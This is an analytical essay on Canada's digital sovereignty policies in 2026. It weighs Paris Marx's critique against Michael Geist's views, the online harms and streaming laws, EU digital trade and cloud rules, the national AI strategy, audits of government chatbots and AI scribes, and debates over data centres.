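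Carney's AI minister said early on that the government would avoid "over-indexing" on regulation, but the government returned to the question of safeguards in its June 2026 AI strategy. That month it also returned to online harms with Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The bill would create a regulator to oversee the safety of social media and AI chatbots, especially for children, according to *MP Vince Gasparro leads roundtable on Bill C-34* (Ahmed, 2026). It would also bar under-16s from having social media accounts. The House of Commons heritage committee was still studying the bill in early December 2026, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expected changes.

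Marx likes the bill's design. His essay *Social Media Policy Is Evolving Beyond Age Limits*, quoted by Pixel Envy under the same title, argues that the press paid too much attention to the age limit. The limit "serves as a stick" to make companies adopt safer designs, and platforms that do so can win an exemption. Australia's law offers no such exemption. Marx still accepts imperfect rules. After comparing regulation in the United States, Britain and Australia, he concluded that "the perfect is the enemy of the good", according to Belshaw's *Now is the time to be even more aggressive*.

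The exemption's value depends on design standards that don't exist yet. Pixel Envy expects many platforms to find it easier to check everyone's age than to redesign their feeds. Geist makes a related complaint in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026): government MPs now call the ban an "exemption model", but the bill leaves dozens of key issues to later regulations. OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, asked the committee to make the new regulator more independent, require platforms' safety plans to protect rights, and rethink the age checks, as Schuler reported in *OpenMedia to CHPC*. These objections concern how the bill would work, and Marx could accept most of them without changing his view of American power.

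The Online Streaming Act has lost its most expensive part, the requirement that foreign streaming services contribute money to Canadian culture. The broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, had ordered the contributions under the act. In June 2026 the government announced that it would dismantle those rulings, and a court filing in July confirmed the plan. Canada has kept the power to make services promote Canadian work, a requirement known as discoverability. In the last days of the August talks, its negotiators reportedly refused an American demand to change the discoverability rules.

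Bill 109, Quebec's law on French-language content on streaming services, may also have been an American target, but it faces a serious legal objection within Canada too. Geist considers it unconstitutional because broadcasting is a federal matter, and he predicts in *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S* (2026) that Ottawa would support a court challenge.

The Online News Act has survived so far but may not last. During the summer, the columnist Justin Ling reported that publishers had been told to prepare for its end. Collins (2026) reports in *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* that in November a lobby group for Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple raised both the news and streaming laws with American trade negotiators.

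According to Geist, the government is willing to cut mandatory payments for culture and news but wants to keep its power over how services distribute and promote culture. The digital services tax fits this pattern because it was a payment, and C-34 fits because it regulates American platforms without requiring them to pay. This pattern describes the record more accurately than Marx's "rapid erosion" of efforts to rein in American companies. The retreat is still considerable, because the payments for culture and news were supposed to support Canadian journalism and television.

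### The rules Marx wants

The 2024 plan that Marx helped write goes much further than anything Canada has given up. Rikap and colleagues propose a tax on a large digital company's total revenue in each country, and another on the money it makes from data it collects for free. They would also let governments put tariffs on digital imports, which would require the World Trade Organization to end its moratorium on such duties. Some of the revenue would pay for the public digital stack.

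To increase competition, they would stop dominant companies from extending their control through mergers, venture investments and alliances, and would undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. But they don't think competition works everywhere. A search engine improves as more people use it, so splitting one up could make the service worse. A government could instead regulate it as a utility, force it to license its algorithms, or, as they would prefer, offer a public alternative.

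The data rules are based on the idea that most data is social, so individual consent alone cannot protect people. Data taken from a country would have to be anonymous and serve public research there, perhaps under a public steward. AI companies would need permission to train models on material from the internet. Governments could also hold a golden share in the local affiliates of important companies, allowing them to outvote all other shareholders in certain circumstances.

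The plan would hold the leading companies responsible for the working conditions of the people who label and sort their data, and would require international collective bargaining. It would also forbid technologies that replace labour "without offering meaningful alternatives". That rule could prohibit much ordinary automation, depending on what counts as meaningful.

The plan offers little to a country that acts first and alone. Trump broke off talks over a 3 per cent tax, and a golden share in Google's Canadian subsidiary would surely provoke him more. Rikap and colleagues accept that success depends on "a concerted international effort", which is why so much of Marx's argument rests on finding partners.

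### Europe as an alternative

After the American talks failed, Canada moved quickly towards the European Union. At a summit in Montreal on 30 October 2026, the two sides announced a digital trade agreement, possible investments in digital infrastructure and closer cooperation on regulation, as Scott (2026) described in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*.

Geist doubts that this makes Canada more sovereign. In *Elbows Up With Europe Too* (2026), he argues that it replaces American pressure with European pressure, since the EU also uses the size of its market to push smaller partners towards its rules. Washington has lately relied on tariffs, while Brussels prefers treaties, market access and regulatory review.

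The trade agreement gives him some support. Its text is not yet public, but Geist expects it to follow the EU's earlier agreement with Singapore, whose contents he lists in *Canada’s First Digital Trade Agreement* (2026). The EU-Singapore agreement protects data flows, bans requirements to store data locally and restricts forced disclosure of source code, which are three of the four limits that Marx objects to in CUSMA. It also permanently bans customs duties on electronic transmissions. The same ban in Canada's agreement would rule out the digital tariffs in the 2024 plan.

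The exclusions are more favourable to Marx's position. The EU's model leaves out broadcasting and any information that a government holds or has others process for it, so Canada could still require its government data to stay in the country. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* says that Canada will keep its ability to regulate areas including privacy, culture, procurement and public-sector data.

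A second arrangement, on cloud services, has stricter conditions. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance. Foreign-controlled providers could not reach the third level, for sensitive public work, unless the Commission recognized their home country as an "associated" one. Before the summit, a leaked draft statement showed that Canada wanted this status. Geist (2026), in *What If the U.S. Demanded This?*, lists what a country must do to qualify:

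- hold an EU decision that its privacy law is adequate
- have no power over providers that conflicts with EU limits on foreign governments' access to data
- have no law that forces providers to degrade a service or enforce sanctions that are illegitimate under European law
- place no obstacles in the way of supplying advanced technology
- keep its market open to EU cloud services
- give EU providers equivalent access to public contracts

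Geist asks how Canadians would react if Washington demanded the same. It's a fair question, and the last two conditions would make it hard to reserve federal cloud contracts for Canadian companies. But under the second and third, Canada would promise not to take data or cut off service through a company under its control, which is what Marx fears the United States might do. The penalties also differ, since a Canadian cloud company that failed to qualify would mainly lose the chance to win sensitive European contracts, whereas the American tariffs hit trade that Canada already had. Brussels could, however, apply more pressure by using its power to restrict transfers of personal data.

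Marx's call to work with Europe only partly answers Geist. He wants countries to build public services together, and the 2024 plan would put international infrastructure under institutions that the participating countries jointly control. Canada would then help write the rules it followed, whereas under the proposed cloud law the Commission would write them and decide whether Canada complied. Geist (2026) reports in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 281* that the Montreal summit also promised reciprocal access to cloud and AI markets. This access mostly helps companies sell across the Atlantic, and Marx told his Berlin audience to abandon the shareholder model those companies follow.

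A Crown corporation might fit the European conditions better than a policy of buying Canadian. A government that runs its own servers has no cloud contract to open to European bidders, although it would still have to buy equipment and perhaps software. Canada could then seek access to the European market for its private companies without handing federal data to a European company.

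## The national AI strategy of 2026 and Marx's objections to it

Marx wants a public body to take over government email, storage and office software because governments can't do without them. He is much less sure that governments need generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, whoever owns it. The Carney government has made the rapid spread of AI a central economic policy, so he and the government disagree most on this point.

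### Solomon's first speech and the Cohere agreement

In June 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence, told an audience in Ottawa that he would put AI's economic potential ahead of regulation. Marx replied the next month in The Breach, a non-profit Canadian news site, arguing that other governments had already hurt people by automating in a hurry. One of his examples is Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which wrongly told welfare recipients that they owed money. It ended in a class action settlement that Marx puts at A$1.8 billion for 443,000 people. Robodebt relied on crude income averaging, so it is a better warning about careless automation than about AI.

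Marx was also suspicious of an agreement that Carney had just signed with Britain and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses and governments. Cohere was to speed up the adoption of AI in the Canadian public service, and Carney would not say what this meant for jobs. Marx thought the government might use AI to justify layoffs. The government later planned to shrink the public service while investing in digital transformation, which fits that suspicion, although a government short of money might have made the cuts anyway.

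Marx saw Carney as following Keir Starmer's Labour government in Britain, which had overridden local opposition to data centres, pushed AI into schools and proposed letting AI companies train on artists' work without consent or payment. In June 2026 he wrote in Disconnect that Britain had even used chatbots to draft laws, and that France was presenting itself as a third AI power beside the United States and China. He thought Canada had joined them in offering the industry whatever it wanted in the hope of attracting investment.

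### What AI for All promises

The government launched AI for All on 4 June 2026, after a consultation that drew more than 11,000 submissions. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) starts from how little Canadian businesses use AI. Only 12 per cent used it to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. Among small and medium-sized firms, the figure was about 8 per cent, compared with 26 per cent in Germany and 18 per cent in France. The government wants 60 per cent of businesses to have adopted AI tools by 2034.

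To get there, a federal development bank will offer small firms $500 million in financing, and regional development agencies will receive another $500 million to promote adoption. Anyone will be able to take free introductory training, some of it through public libraries. Every post-secondary student will have access to a "trusted" AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The government expects adoption to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031, but does not estimate how many jobs adoption will eliminate.

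The planned safeguards include a new consumer privacy law, online safety laws, legal tools against deepfakes, and a certification program to help buyers recognize trustworthy products. The Canadian AI Safety Institute will get $50 million to study risks and evaluate models. There is no general AI law to replace the one the government abandoned in 2025.

The strategy includes more than $2 billion in spending, some of it previously announced, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). The Canadian Press called the document light on timelines and details in a summary republished as Darpan's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026). Marx had a similar complaint. In *Canada’s Government Is Rushing AI Adoption*, Marx and Hadrian Mertins-Kirkwood of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives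 discussed Carney's inability to describe how adoption would work or how Canadians would benefit.

The government has a case for moving fast. In the launch statement from the Prime Minister of Canada (2026), Carney said that AI could shorten emergency room waits and make small businesses more competitive. The strategy cites forecasts that wider adoption would raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1 per cent a year, which would add up to a large gain if sustained for a decade. It also warns that the countries that lead in AI will shape the markets and standards that everyone else has to accept.

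The strategy's best example is CHARTWatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that monitors patients' vital signs and warns staff hours before someone is likely to deteriorate. Unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 per cent after the hospital turned it on, according to a study in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*. But CHARTWatch predicts events from medical data and does not write text, so its success is little evidence about the chatbots that Marx objects to. The strategy calls both "AI", so readers can easily mistake a success with one for evidence about the other.

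### Ignorance or experience

A week after the launch, Marx (2026), in *On AI Safety Concerns, Mark Carney Is Out of Step with Canadians*, attacked the strategy's emphasis on "AI literacy". He thinks the government treats opposition as a gap in knowledge that training will close, and writes that "if anyone needs better literacy on AI", it is Carney. He says people oppose generative AI because they have watched false and worthless material fill their social media feeds and companies copy artists' work, and have seen news reports of people who killed themselves after becoming dependent on chatbots.

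Marx exaggerates one part of the plan. He writes that the government will train 90,000 young people to be "advocates" of AI in small businesses, but the strategy describes up to 90,000 jobs and work placements, half of them through existing student employment programs.

The government's evidence for a literacy problem is an international study that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries on AI training and literacy and 42nd on trust in AI. These rankings don't show that training would produce trust, since people who distrust AI may also avoid learning about it. Among businesses that have not adopted AI, 78 per cent told Statistics Canada that they did not see how it would benefit their goods or services. The government calls this "a translation problem", but some of those businesses may be right that AI would not benefit what they sell.

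Marx's main evidence about public opinion is the Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026), an online survey from May. The institute gives the sample as 1,803 adults, though its charts show 1,680. Marx correctly reports that 68 per cent wanted heavy regulation even if it slowed development. The only alternative, besides "not sure", was to let technology companies regulate themselves, so people who wanted moderate rules had no option that matched their view. An earlier Leger poll of 1,518 people, which CTV News reported in August 2025, used a milder question and found 85 per cent in favour of regulation. Support is clearly broad, but neither result shows whether it comes from experience or from unfamiliarity, which is the point in dispute.

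In the Angus Reid survey, 70 per cent of respondents said Ottawa should be cautious about adopting AI in its own operations, and only 20 per cent wanted it to invest actively. This answer would have supported Marx's case better. However, 74 per cent also doubted that any government could regulate AI quickly enough, which is a problem for anyone trying to win public support for a larger state role in technology.

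### Two audits and a workplace survey

Marx says the government should know better from its own failures, citing a federal chatbot that gave wrong tax advice "66 per cent of the time". The figure comes from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), for which auditors asked the chatbot, Charlie, six questions and got two correct answers. Even if the six had been a random sample of taxpayers' questions, that result would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent.

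Charlie was also the wrong kind of chatbot for Marx's purpose. It followed fixed rules and was not generative AI, as CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) explains. The auditor general told MPs that Charlie held only general information on personal income tax, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, although the auditors had also asked it about benefits and business taxes. Publicly available AI tools answered five of the same six questions correctly. Human agents did worse than both Charlie and those tools on individual tax, answering 17 per cent of the auditors' general questions accurately.

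The test therefore gives some support to replacing Charlie with generative AI, which the tax agency did in November 2025. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reported that the new version was about 90 per cent accurate in the agency's tests before release, but that the agency says it can't confirm the chatbot's accuracy in real use. The experts quoted by CFJC Today thought it risky to turn to AI while the agency's staff struggled to give correct answers.

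The second audit is much stronger evidence, though Marx misstates it. He writes that AI scribes, which turn a doctor's conversation with a patient into medical notes, recorded the wrong drug "60 per cent of the time". The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a test in which 20 approved suppliers each processed the same two simulated consultations. Twelve of the 20 systems, or 60 per cent, recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. This figure is a share of products and does not measure how often any of them makes the mistake in a clinic.

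Nine of the systems that Ontario approved invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. Accuracy counted for only 4 per cent of a supplier's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30 per cent, and a supplier could score zero on accuracy and still pass. This is a warning for any policy of buying Canadian, because a government that favoured local suppliers approved products that did not work well.

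The responsible minister replied that medical practitioners always review the notes, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). But the systems did not require doctors to confirm that they had done so. Doctors who use the tools argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the province's willingness to trust what suppliers reported about their own products was a bigger problem than the invented details that made headlines. The federal strategy says an Alberta scribe lets emergency doctors see up to 20 per cent more patients per shift. A good scribe may well be worth having, but Ontario's process for finding one was poor.

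The workplace survey is the weakest of the three. In his 2025 article, Marx wrote that 77 per cent of employees said generative AI had created more work for them, "not less". Monahan and Burlacu (2024), in *From Burnout to Balance*, reported that 77 per cent of employees who used AI said it had lowered their productivity and added to their workload "in at least one way". Someone who spent an hour learning a tool that then saved a week of work could truthfully agree. The survey, which dates from the spring of 2024, covered 2,500 people, but only 625 were full-time employees. Half were executives and a quarter were freelancers. Its publisher, Upwork, runs a marketplace for freelancers, and the report recommends hiring more of them.

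### What AI can do and what an economy gains

Marx explained his view of AI most fully in July 2026 in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI* (Marx, 2026), which compares Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Marx supports the two American politicians' joint proposal for a national moratorium on new AI data centres, but he objects to the rest of Sanders's approach. Sanders calls AI almost certainly the most transformational technology in history, worries about mass job losses, and wants a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of large AI companies. Marx thinks this repeats the companies' own exaggerations. He prefers Ocasio-Cortez's approach because she concentrates on harms that people already suffer, such as sexual deepfakes and delusions that chatbots encourage, and on the damage a collapse of the AI boom could do.

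His preference depends on a low estimate of what AI can do. He endorses the writer Ted Chiang's phrase "autocomplete on steroids" and says a chatbot only looks for the parts of its dataset that best match a question. In fact, a language model calculates its response from numerical values set during training and doesn't search the training data.

AI agents have also improved quickly at practical work. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for one of its models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model still fails on most of the projects, but such a rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the claim that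 the companies are mostly selling hype.

The evidence on whether AI benefits an economy is more favourable to Marx's position. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman describes the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large". He estimates that data centre construction has raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent so far, but that figure measures spending on AI, which can rise whether or not AI later makes anyone more productive.

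A simple example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a company gives each project to an AI agent first, checks the result, and pays a person to redo the failures. With a success rate of 41.3 per cent, the company saves money only if running the agent and checking its work cost less than 41.3 per cent of the person's fee. At 2.5 per cent, the approach would almost never have been worth trying. Both the checking and the computing can be expensive. Marx cites Uber, which spent its annual AI budget in four months and whose president said the spending was becoming "harder to justify". In the wider economy, much work is very different from a freelance project, and firms take years to reorganize around a new tool. Some of the gain in Canada would also go to American suppliers.

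Marx reasonably doubts the government's productivity forecasts, but he should not infer from weak economic statistics that the technology is weak. That inference also undermines his argument about sovereignty. If chatbots were nearly useless, Canada would lose little when an American company withdrew one. The more useful they become, the more work governments and businesses will give them, and the more damage losing access would do. Marx could make a stronger case against depending on American companies for the technology by taking its progress seriously.

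### How much sovereignty the strategy buys

Marx and the government now describe the problem in similar terms. The strategy says that Canadian infrastructure must not depend on platforms that a foreign government can restrict or withdraw, and that reliance on foreign models creates "potential points of leverage". It promises a public supercomputer for researchers and smaller companies by 2031, the part closest to what Marx wants. It also provides for the government to take ownership stakes in promising AI companies.

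The government estimates that Canada's commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. It expects the big foreign cloud companies to supply much of this, and says it will "continue to welcome" their investment. The Canadian partnerships it is negotiating have proposed only 850 megawatts by 2030, about 15 per cent of the total. They could eventually grow to 2.3 gigawatts, but the strategy gives no date for this.

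The strategy presents Cohere as proof that Canada can compete at the frontier of AI. It does not mention that Cohere is spending its federal money on computing from CoreWeave, an American company that Washington could order to stop serving it. The strategy does acknowledge that nearly all the chips AI needs are made abroad.

The adoption target may leave Canada more dependent on American companies than it was in 2026. A business counts towards the 60 per cent whichever AI tool it uses, and the easiest one to adopt is often an add-on to the Microsoft or Google software it already has. The promise of AI agents for students also leaves the supplier unspecified, so meeting that goal could have the same effect.

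Canada has a better alternative for the models than for the chips. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the numerical values that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. No supplier can switch off a copy already on someone else's servers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was about six months behind.

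A Canadian public body could therefore run a model close to the frontier on its own computers without a contract with any American AI company. It would need enough chips, and staff to test the model for security flaws and political bias. It would also depend on Chinese companies for new versions, though the old ones would still run if those companies stopped publishing. This approach suits Marx's plan for a public agency that adapts open-source software. The strategy also supports open-source AI, with a shared library of tools, but sets no budget for it.

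### Opposing hyperscale and wanting public data centres

Marx published *Hyperscale* in October 2026. He campaigns against data centres but also wants the government to build them, and he distinguishes between the two by size and purpose. Introducing the book in Disconnect, he says that development on the scale of the AI boom is "inherently unsustainable", and that people could develop technology for the public good instead of for shareholders. He began work on the book after hearing how communities in Ireland, Chile, Virginia and Oregon were struggling with the demands of very large data centres, before chatbots increased those demands. According to The Breach's *The threat of hyperscale AI data centres* (2026), the book also follows people who fought back, and the Council of Canadians, an advocacy group, sponsored his Canadian book tour.

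Marx's position is consistent as long as the public data centres stay small. Hosting a government's email and records takes far less computing than training AI models and selling them to the world. But a Crown corporation would have to meet whatever demand for AI the public service had, so Marx's plan works only if the government shares his scepticism about the technology. Otherwise, it might build a publicly owned version of what he opposes.

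Public ownership would not necessarily satisfy people who live near data centres either. In May 2026 hundreds of people marched in Vancouver against two AI data centres that Telus, a Canadian telecommunications company, plans to build there with federal support. They objected to the electricity and water the buildings would use, despite the Canadian ownership. Hamilton, Ontario, imposed a moratorium on data centre plans after strong local opposition. In the Angus Reid survey, 46 per cent of Canadians said the country needs its own AI infrastructure and 25 per cent dismissed the concern, but 68 per cent would oppose a large AI data centre within a few blocks of their home.

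The government replies that Canada is a good place to build, because its climate makes cooling cheap and more than 83 per cent of its electricity comes from low-emission sources. But it concedes in the strategy that little power is available for large AI projects today, and that Canada will have to double its electricity infrastructure by 2050. Until the grid grows, clean power that goes to a data centre can't replace fossil fuels in heating or transport.
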